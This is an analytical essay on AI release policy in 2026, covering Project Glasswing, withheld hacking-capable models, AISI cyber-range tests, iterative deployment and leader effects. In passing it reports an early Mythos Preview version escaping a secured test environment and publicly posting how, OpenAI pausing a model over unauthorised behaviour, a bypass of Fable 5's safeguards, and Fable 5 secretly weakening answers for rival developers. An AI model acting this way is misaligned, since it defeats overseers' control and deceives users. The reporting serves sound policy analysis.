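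In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after several weeks of work with existing partners, software maintainers and the US government. It looked for organisations where a breach of their code would be catastrophic, including suppliers of power, water and health care. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

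In the same announcement, on June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The release can be reconciled with that statement because Fable 5 passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Approved organisations could use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

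Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for all customers. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration of this method had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored access worldwide.

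Anthropic has kept the two-version system. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes November's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same model, with safeguards in the public version that block risky work. But on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Customers kept the models they already had, including Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier.

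OpenAI had a different reason for halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28. Its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour by the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Giving defenders a head start doesn't help much with that problem. If a model might disobey its users, giving it to a few hospitals and power companies first puts the most important systems at risk first.

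### How long a head start lasts

A little arithmetic shows what a head start can achieve. Suppose attackers will have a similar model in T months. Defenders repair r flaws a month, and users take d months to install each repair. The number of flaws that defenders have closed by the time attackers arrive is about

r × (T − d).

Anthropic published enough data to try this calculation on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It scanned more than 1,000 projects and expected about 3,900 of the model's findings to be real, serious flaws. By May 22 it had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had repaired 75 of them, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). If those repairs took the six weeks since the April announcement, the repair rate r was about 50 a month. At that rate, repairing all 3,900 would take six and a half years. With T at four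 months and d at one month, defenders would repair about 150, or 4%.

This early figure is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days for repairing a flaw before its details become public, and that it had probably failed to count some repairs. But even at ten times the rate, the work would take about eight months. Counting also gives every flaw equal weight, though one in a popular browser matters more than dozens in software few people use.

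The delay comes mostly from people. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic's original funding did not fit this problem very well, because it offered $100 million of free use of the model, which finds flaws, but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, whose members have to repair them. The company has since said it will shift its support towards repairs, and many partners now use the model to write them.

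Companies that repair their own code move much faster. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers also used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These repairs support the case against withholding, because a restricted model helps only the defenders who are given access. The best reply is that a weaker public model had already given everyone else plenty of flaws to repair.

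Rivals caught up quickly. On August 7, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have Critical hacking abilities. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI kept access to such abilities scarce for longer by limiting Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer that published the weights of a similar model would end that scarcity, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they run themselves. If Chinese open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated, a Chinese open-weight model could have matched Mythos Preview between August and November, though the lag may be longer for hacking.

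Falling costs then spread the capability from a few organisations to many. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which halves it in a little over three months. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

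Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on the search that found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. If the cost of such searches falls at Epoch's average rate, the same work will cost about $1,500 after one year and $120 after two. The cost of hacking may not follow Epoch's trend for science questions, but Anthropic's own prices have also fallen. Mythos 5.2 is a better model than Mythos Preview and costs 68% less per unit of text than Preview did seven months earlier.

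A head start of this kind therefore lasts months, and companies in the field seem to agree. In August, more than 100 of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In their letter, they urged readers to use the "defenders' window", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

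A published repair can even help attackers for a while, because it shows where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview could turn that information into an attack on users who hadn't updated yet. New models also find flaws that older ones missed, so defenders need another head start each time. Still, giving the makers of the main browsers and operating systems a few months of exclusive use protects billions of people, with little downside for anyone else. The case for withholding Mythos Preview is much stronger than OpenAI's was for GPT-2, because defenders had a specific job to do and could check when they had done it.

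### Secret mathematics

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods and the dates of the discoveries secret.

Anthropic had handled earlier findings differently. In July it published weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in two cryptographic algorithms, and these weaknesses didn't threaten systems in use, according to L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test*. Publishing harmless results lets other experts check and learn from them, but releasing a method that works against widely used cryptography would give it to criminals and spy agencies before anyone could replace the affected systems.

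Replacement is slow because the flaw is in the mathematics, so patching one program won't remove it. Everyone who relies on the old methods has to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards built on different mathematics. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected their move to take several more years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Most hospitals and local governments have far fewer engineers. In the formula, r is low and d is long, so defenders need a large T.

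Organisations may not get a head start on replacing vulnerable systems. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do the same. Announcing the weaknesses gives rivals a reason to look for them, although without the announcement few organisations would have hurried to replace systems that seemed to work. A head start also wouldn't protect messages that spies have already copied and stored to decrypt later.

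The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. Both companies appear to be continuing, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If so, keeping the findings secret won't stop adversaries for long either, and the value of secrecy depends almost entirely on how many organisations replace their cryptography in the meantime.

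### Who gets protected

Withholding a finished system lets a private company decide who can defend themselves. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners, set their security requirements and judged whose software mattered most. Its criteria were sensible, but organisations it left out had no right of appeal.

A company can also use this power against competitors. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited the model's help with developing frontier language models and did not tell users when the limits applied. A rival researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model was weak or Anthropic was limiting it. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and defended them as a way to avoid helping the developers most likely to break its rules. Fortune (2026) reported that, after complaints, the company apologised and made the limits visible.

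Anthropic's defenders can reply that releasing a dangerous model is a private decision too, and that the people it harms can't appeal either. A company can also widen access later, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. These are good reasons to prefer restriction when in doubt, but they don't show that the company should decide who gets access. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

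Protection also differs between countries. All 11 outside launch partners are headquartered in the United States, and most countries still had no partner after the June expansion. The June order then showed that the US government could cut off foreign defenders overnight. When it began to relax the order, selected American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first.

Shared software makes up for part of this, because a repair to Windows, Linux or Firefox protects users in Nairobi as well as in New York, provided they install it. But it doesn't fix a tax system or hospital database that only one country uses. The US government, whose NSA breaks foreign codes, also learned about the cryptographic weaknesses before the people who might want to keep secrets from it. Any government can adopt the new standards, but most have to plan the move without knowing which of their systems are weak.

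### Checking what outsiders can't see

A claim that a model is too dangerous to release is also good advertising. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, also complained that partners had repaired almost nothing and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. The British tests are good evidence that he was wrong about the model's ability, at least for carrying out attacks. He was right that repairs were slow, according to Anthropic's own figures.

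A model can be dangerous even if withholding it brings publicity. The developer Simon Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he expected that Anthropic's caution was warranted. Anthropic could point to actual flaws in software that people had reviewed for decades, whereas OpenAI had offered little evidence of harm in 2019.

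Anthropic also partly addressed the problem of trust. For many of the flaws it could not yet describe, it published a hash, a short code computed from the full report. Nobody can reconstruct the report from the hash, but once the report is published, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that Anthropic had exactly that text in April. Anthropic promised to publish the report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw, and readers have to wait until then to judge how serious the flaw is.

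The December statement on cryptography contains no such commitment. Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained after the July results that some attacks are easy to check if the finder shares the code, because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers a secret key. For subtler results, experts may need to examine even a computer-checked proof, in case it proves the wrong statement. The public has to rely on the companies and on governments to verify December's findings. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, but the United States had briefed the agency.

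### Use inside the company

A withheld model can still do harm from inside the company that built it. The Decoder reported that during Anthropic's internal testing, an early version of Mythos Preview got out of a secured environment, reached the internet and posted details of how it had done so on public websites. Anthropic says that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier models but that its mistakes could do more damage because it was more capable.

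Withholding a model does not slow the race either if the company still uses it to build the next one. A developer that withholds a model for safety should therefore also restrict its own use of it. Anthropic has begun to do this. It has delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, in addition to the 14-day wait before it uses new models for capabilities research, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A delay to "full" deployment still allows partial use, and only Anthropic's staff and the evaluators it admits can see how much partial use occurs.

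## Is it better for the public to adapt step by step?

When only a few chosen companies can use a model, everyone else learns very little from it. Iterative deployment is meant to avoid this. OpenAI made the case for it in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. By releasing weaker versions and learning from them, OpenAI hoped to avoid situations in which society has only "one shot to get it right".

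The argument for adapting step by step combines three claims. First, public use of AI reveals faults that tests miss, because most expert predictions about AI have been wrong. Second, institutions need time and experience to adjust the economy and write rules. Third, people can judge only what they have experienced, so they should work out what they want from AI while the stakes are fairly low.

These claims support different policies. Finding faults takes many users but perhaps not much time. A parliament may need years to pass a law on AI hacking, but its members don't have to use a hacking model first. And the public can only form a useful opinion of frontier AI if it can use something close to what the companies have.

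OpenAI has kept the policy while growing more relaxed about society's ability to cope. *AI progress and recommendations*, which OpenAI published in November 2025, observed that daily life barely changed when computers learned to hold a convincing conversation, and predicted that it would keep changing slowly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company now describes its decision to hold back GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that came from imagining AGI as a sudden breakthrough. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed, saying that GPT-2's gradual release already followed the iterative approach.

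In 2023, OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans to keep releasing models if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. It also said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt, even if they had solved the technical problems of alignment. More recently, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* called for an organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when necessary.

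### What society gains by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have damaging uses, which a "disaster" would reveal. Some of the sectors that had switched by then could not switch back. Society learns about the danger by waiting, since each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming.

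A sector should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the lasting loss from being stuck.

Here μ is the chance that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it strikes if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. In the paper's example these start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to 0.5%, so a sector should wait until a year's gain is more than 0.5% of what it would lose by being stuck.

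After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The yearly gain grows over the same period because the new technology pulls further ahead of the old one. Sectors switch in order from least to most dangerous, and the whole economy takes about 40 years to adopt the new technology.

A technology that improves faster should sometimes be adopted more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage, so losses in a sector that can't stop using it grow as the technology improves. They discount the future at 4% a year, so a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows at rate g has a discounted total of 1/(0.04 − g). That total is about 71 if the technology improves by 2.6% a year and 500 if it improves by 3.8%. In the faster case, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A short delay also matters less in that case, because more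 of the benefit lies far in the future.

This result holds only if the damage in a sector exceeds everything the technology produces there. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The figure of 60 years is also sensitive to the assumed growth rate, because 3.8% is so close to the 4% discount rate. At 3.2% growth, the total loss would be 125 instead of 500.

Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also adopt it in the wrong order. AI disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use at different rates in different sectors, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

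OpenAI could cite this model in favour of gradual change, but it doesn't support the industry's schedule. The best path in the model takes decades and delays adoption in the most dangerous sectors. AI companies release new systems every few months, to customers in almost every sector at once.

### When people learn only through use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harm shows up only in use, and that people are more likely to notice it when more of them use a system. If so, society learns nothing by waiting, and rapid adoption can be the better way to deal with uncertainty.

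In a two-period example based on Gans's model, suppose an AI system brings a benefit worth 10 in each period if everyone uses it, but there is a 20% chance that it also does damage worth 40. One period of full use is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2 on average.

If people can stop using the system, they should all adopt it immediately. The first period is worth 2 on average, and by the end of it everyone knows whether the system is harmful. They keep it only if it is safe, so the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the total is 10. If nobody uses the system in the first period, nobody learns whether it is harmful, and using it in the second period gives a total of only 2 on average.

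If people can't stop, immediate adoption by everyone is much less attractive. There is a 20% chance that they will be stuck in the second period with a net loss of 30, so that period is worth 8 − 6 = 2 and the total is 4. The total rises to 4.7 if only about two thirds of people adopt at first, because they will probably discover any harm and the other third can then avoid it.

The answer changes again if people learn from laboratory tests. Suppose tests have a 50% chance of revealing the harm during the first period, whether or not anyone is using the system. The table shows the best choice in each case and its total value.

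| How people learn | If they can stop using the system | If they can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Everyone adopts now (10) | About two thirds adopt now (4.7) |
| Only through tests | Everyone adopts now (7) | Nobody adopts yet (5) |

With a 30% chance of harm, using the system for one period loses 2 on average. Trying it is still worthwhile if people can learn whether it is harmful only by using it and can stop if it is, because the expected gain afterwards is 7. If they can't stop, nobody should adopt it.

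The case for early release is therefore strongest when tests can't find a harm but people can undo it. Gans thinks tests work well when the laboratory resembles real life, as it often does for drugs and building safety, and less well when AI changes how people behave. No developer could have learned in a laboratory what would happen to homework once every pupil had a chatbot. Gans suggests chatbots may demotivate students at first but later give them new, more personal ways to learn. By contrast, Acemoglu and Lensman use schools as an example of a change that may be impossible to reverse. Because even economists disagree about cases like this, developers will often be unsure which column of the table applies.

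Hacking is easier to judge, and it is a reason not to rely on the public adapting step by step. Testers can measure how well a model breaks into a simulated network before its release, and nobody can take back stolen data.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The size of each step matters less if society has decades to adjust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that it probably does. They distinguish between inventing better models, building useful products, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to be redesigned around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to keep AI in a few hands.

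OpenAI treats gradual adaptation as one of two possibilities. In its 2025 statement, it said that conventional policy should work if AI develops like the printing press or the internet. If superintelligence instead arrives faster than any earlier technology, OpenAI doubts that typical regulation could do much and expects that the company would have to work closely with several governments.

Some of the evidence from 2026 favours Narayanan and Kapoor, because it is roughly what one would expect of a normal technology. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses with abilities that ordinary criminals already had. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security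 Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, as saying that the tools and standards to stop such attacks already exist.

But the attacks also reveal a weakness in the argument. Large organisations are slow to adopt AI because they have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and find the money. Criminal gangs have few of these problems. Slow organisations are also slow to defend themselves, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for long-standing weaknesses that AI can find. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Victims may have become better at recognising such attacks, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

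One of the targets was the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British pensions and benefits. It announced on November 27 that some of its online services were disrupted, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said three days later that attackers appeared to have used AI. Investigators have not published their findings. Some services were still offline a week later, but the department kept making these payments as normal. The country therefore coped with this attack reasonably well.

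### How much time defenders had

Hacking is a good test of step-by-step adaptation because Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how models' hacking ability has changed from one to the next. It builds simulated computer networks, called ranges, and directs models to attack them. The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial site. Zero Energy, the hardest, is a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The table shows how models did during 2026.

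| Reported | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 attempts |
| By May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones: 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones: 6 of 10; Cooling Tower: 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy: no successes |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy: every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 |

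Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that AISI gave the models a goal but no hints. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

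The result doesn't mean that these models can break into any company. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. AISI also disabled one of the usual Windows protections for technical reasons, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Haigh cautioned that the test wasn't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, given the security his agency usually finds.

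Defenders therefore had about eight months between the report of a model that could take over a weak network and that of models that could take over a strong one. The real gap was shorter, because GPT-6 Astra came out about five months after Mythos Preview, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*. AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year, and the models still exceeded them.

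Another deadline comes when anyone can download a similar model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the interval before this happens "preparation time". The NCSC expects open-weight models with hacking abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027. They may also be cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, which got about as far. A run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse, cost about $1.19.

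The early warning was useful, because AISI began building harder ranges after April and security agencies told organisations to prepare. But Haigh acknowledged in December that none of his advice was new. Parliament had still not passed the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would toughen the rules for hospitals, energy and water. Eight months was enough time for officials to issue guidance, but not to pass the bill, let alone replace old computer systems. Governments also got most of the warning from AISI's tests, so this episode is weak evidence that the public had to use the models before institutions could respond.

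### When the steps are too large

Iterative deployment depends on each model being only modestly stronger than the last. On the Zero Energy test, the success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A pass-or-fail test exaggerates such a jump, but the improvement was also large on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the company's easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on its hard ones. Neither model solved any of its "elite" challenges.

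Developers can't easily make hacking ability grow in small steps, because AISI, like Anthropic, has found that it increasingly comes with general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A developer could make the steps smaller by releasing more of the versions it produces during training, since AISI found that a newer version of Mythos Preview did much better than an earlier one. But this wouldn't give society more time to adapt.

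The time available to adapt is shrinking because AI models' hacking ability is improving at an increasing rate. AISI measures the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If an organisation needs two years to replace its computer systems, the length would grow eightfold in that time at the older rate and about 34-fold at the newer one. AISI warns that the trend rests on few models and is not a forecast.

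Recursive self-improvement could make the steps even larger. OpenAI expects that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant share of its research. In 2023 it wrote that the final stages of the transition to AGI will probably go quickly, even if the transition starts slowly. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called self-improvement "imminent" on December 5, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

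If research inside a company accelerated in this way, no release schedule could keep change gradual. People would have no time to adapt to each model if the company released them frequently, and would fall further and further behind the company if it didn't. OpenAI responds that the world should be able to slow frontier development so that society's defences can keep up. That is reasonable, but it means iterative deployment works only if somebody can also control the pace of training.

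### Does each release feed the race?

OpenAI itself named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the harms that could make it reconsider its policy. A release can accelerate a race by giving rivals something to copy and taking customers from them until they respond.

Keeping a model private doesn't necessarily slow rivals down either. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on AISI's tests within weeks, so OpenAI must already have been close. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions some sceptics who saw the similar scores as a reason to be calmer about Mythos. The scores are also a reason to doubt that releasing or withholding one model changes the race very much. A habit of releasing every few months affects it more, because it gives each company a regular deadline and a ranking to defend. Companies could keep the benefits of public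 experience with fewer releases, but the first company to slow down would risk losing customers.

### What the public doesn't see

The public can't get used to a model it doesn't have. When OpenAI warned in August that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, customers were still using weaker models. OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for customers.

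People don't see everything a released model can do, either. The public version of Astra has safeguards against hacking, so ordinary customers won't see it take over a network, and most wouldn't ask it to. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that most of the world still thinks of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between typical use and actual ability is "immense". Someone who uses Astra to tidy up emails learns roughly what having a good assistant is like, but almost nothing about what Astra could do to a hospital's computers.

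Companies and governments can close some of this gap by publishing what they find. AISI did so with Zero Energy, and newspaper readers learned more about Astra's hacking from that report than they would have from months of using Astra. But a company can also publish test results for a model it withholds. The claim that people can judge only what they have encountered is therefore a better argument for publishing findings than for releasing models.

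### Harms that allow no second attempt

OpenAI wants to learn from weak models so that nobody has to get a powerful one right at the first attempt. This works if dangerous behaviour appears in a mild form first. The Hugging Face attack was arguably an early warning of this kind, since the agents did limited damage and OpenAI changed its training and monitoring afterwards.

In both economic models, a quiet period is reassuring because people are watching the same technology throughout. A new AI model is partly a new technology, so its predecessor's good record may not apply to it. People who saw GPT-5.6 Sol fail at Zero Energy would have had some reason to think the network was safe, but shortly afterwards its successor broke in every time. If a harm is severe enough and appears only above a certain level of ability, there may be no mild version to learn from, and if the harm is extinction,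 nobody would be left to learn from the first failure.

How a company releases a model also determines whether it can correct a mistake. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall published weights, which is why AISI describes open-weight release of a dangerous model as an irreversible risk. OpenAI's 2023 statement listed both methods as ways to promote the use of AI. In the two-period example, running the model on company computers usually belongs in the column where people can stop, and publishing the weights belongs in the column where they can't.

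Developers can reply that they don't have to release every ability at once. The public versions of Astra and Claude already block some dangerous requests, much as Acemoglu and Lensman would keep a new technology out of the most dangerous sectors for a time. This is the best version of iterative deployment, with early and wide release for uses whose harms people can undo and a long wait for the others. It works only as well as the safeguards, and it doesn't reduce the risk from models inside the companies.

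### Adapting is not agreeing

People adapt to many things they never wanted. If villagers get used to a motorway, that doesn't show they would have voted for it. Likewise, a rising number of ChatGPT users is a poor substitute for a vote or an opinion poll on how fast AI should advance, because each user decides only whether an existing product is worth using.

Many of the people affected don't even get that choice. Benefit claimants who couldn't update their details online in November had no say in whether attackers used AI, and refusing to use it themselves would not have made them safer. Metreweli made the same point about countries when she said that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere."

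OpenAI accepted in 2023 that humanity should determine its own future and that major decisions about AGI need public consultation. Its defenders can argue that experience improves this consultation, because people who have used AI for several years have more informed opinions than people who have only read about it. This is true, but experience does not amount to consent unless someone then asks the public and is prepared to stop if the answer is no.

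## How much depends on the character of the people in charge?

For now, a few chief executives and founders largely set the pace of AI, and no country has put it to a vote. Many people therefore judge the race by its leaders, trusting Amodei more than Altman, for example, or either more than Musk. They assume that because so few people decide, and so little constrains them, a leader's candour, caution, ambition and optimism affect everyone else.

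Suppose one leader were replaced by another plausible candidate while everything else stayed the same, including the rivals, the investors and the evidence about danger. The leader's character matters if the company would then train, test or release its models differently. If it would do much the same, competition determines its decisions, and arguing about who is trustworthy is mostly a distraction.

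*Racing to the Precipice* presents an extreme version of the second view, since the winner's character makes no difference to safety in its model. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) defends a milder version. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but argues that commercial incentives warp good intentions in predictable ways. As evidence, he pointed out in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead in November, though Anthropic announced its training delay eleven days later.

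A leader who is worried about disaster may not want to go slowly. If she trusts her rivals less than herself, she may think that stopping would make disaster more likely. Caution slows a leader down only if she also has some doubt that she would build AI more safely than her rivals. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes from a mathematical model that the people most afraid of disaster have the strongest incentive to race if they also distrust their rivals' safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded by people who feared AI and did not trust the existing leaders to build it.

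### Leaders who died in office

A leader's effect is hard to measure because voters and boards often replace leaders when things are already going badly. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) avoids this problem by studying deaths in office, whose timing has little to do with performance. It covers 57 national leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents after the Second World War, and compares each country's economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

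On average growth neither rose nor fell, but it changed by unusually large amounts in both directions. The variance of these changes was 1.31 times what the countries' ordinary ups and downs would produce. If J is this ratio, σ is the usual variation in a country's yearly growth and T is the number of years on each side of the death, then the effect of having a leader one standard deviation better than average is

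σ × √((J − 1)/T).

With σ at 6 percentage points and T at 5, this comes to about 1.5 points of growth a year, which is a lot. The formula assumes that each leader's quality is unrelated to the last one's, so the true effect is larger if successive leaders tend to be alike. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year afterwards.

The effect came from autocrats, for whom J was 1.62, which implies 2.1 points a year. It was strongest where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders made no detectable difference. This is the best evidence that a leader's character matters more when checks are weak. A founder who controls the votes in a lightly regulated company looks more like an autocrat than like a prime minister, but the comparison is loose because engineers can resign and customers can leave, while a dictator's subjects usually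 can't.

Jones and Olken also measured a different outcome, growth, while the concern with AI is rare disasters. They found no unusual changes in wars, which are closer to that concern, after leaders died, but wars were too rare in their sample to settle the question.

Even if leaders matter in general, it is hard to tell which ones are good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) used decades of growth figures to estimate the contributions of individual national leaders, and found that few were statistically distinguishable from zero. Nobody has a comparable yearly figure for how safely someone runs an AI company, so confident rankings of Altman, Amodei and Musk rest on much less evidence.

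### Do managers have a style?

In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) looked for the same kind of effect in business by following about 500 top managers who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999, to see whether each manager's habits reappeared at the next employer. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, they found that differences between managers explained about 4 more percentage points of the variation in company decisions on average, with 5 points for research spending and 11 for the number of acquisitions. The companies made about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager in the bottom quarter for acquisitions lowered that number by about half an acquisition, and one in the top quarter raised it by nearly as much.

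As a check, Bertrand and Schoar repeated their analysis as if each manager had arrived three years earlier. The pattern almost vanished, which suggests that companies changed after the new manager came and not before. But they did not claim to have shown causation, because a board that wants to buy other companies will hire someone known for doing so.

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) later repeated the analysis in *Revisiting managerial "style"* and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, and these invented careers produced effects about as strong as the real ones. The method may therefore find a style where there is none.

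*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) studied chief executives' departures that boards had not chosen. An early version, which Small (2011) posted as *Managers Who Lack Style*, covered 8,615 companies and counted departures due to death, ill health and, in parts of the study, ordinary retirement. Company policies did not change unusually after such departures, but they changed a lot when a board had decided to replace its chief executive, and more so when it had many candidates. This evidence suggests that a new leader can change a company, but that the board picks a leader who will make the changes it wants. That is somewhat reassuring where a board is free to choose, but much less so where the founders control the company.

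The newest study, *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2026), suggests that small average effects hide large ones in individual cases. It examines 449 deaths of chief executives at American public companies, 152 of them sudden. After a sudden death, the share price fell by about 1% on average over four days, but in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Profits also rose at some companies and fell at others, and these changes cancelled out, which explains why Fee and colleagues saw no average effect on performance. Investors seemed to judge the effects of the deaths well. Within three years, the companies whose shares had reacted worst were failing more often than similar companies, and those whose shares had reacted best were failing less often.

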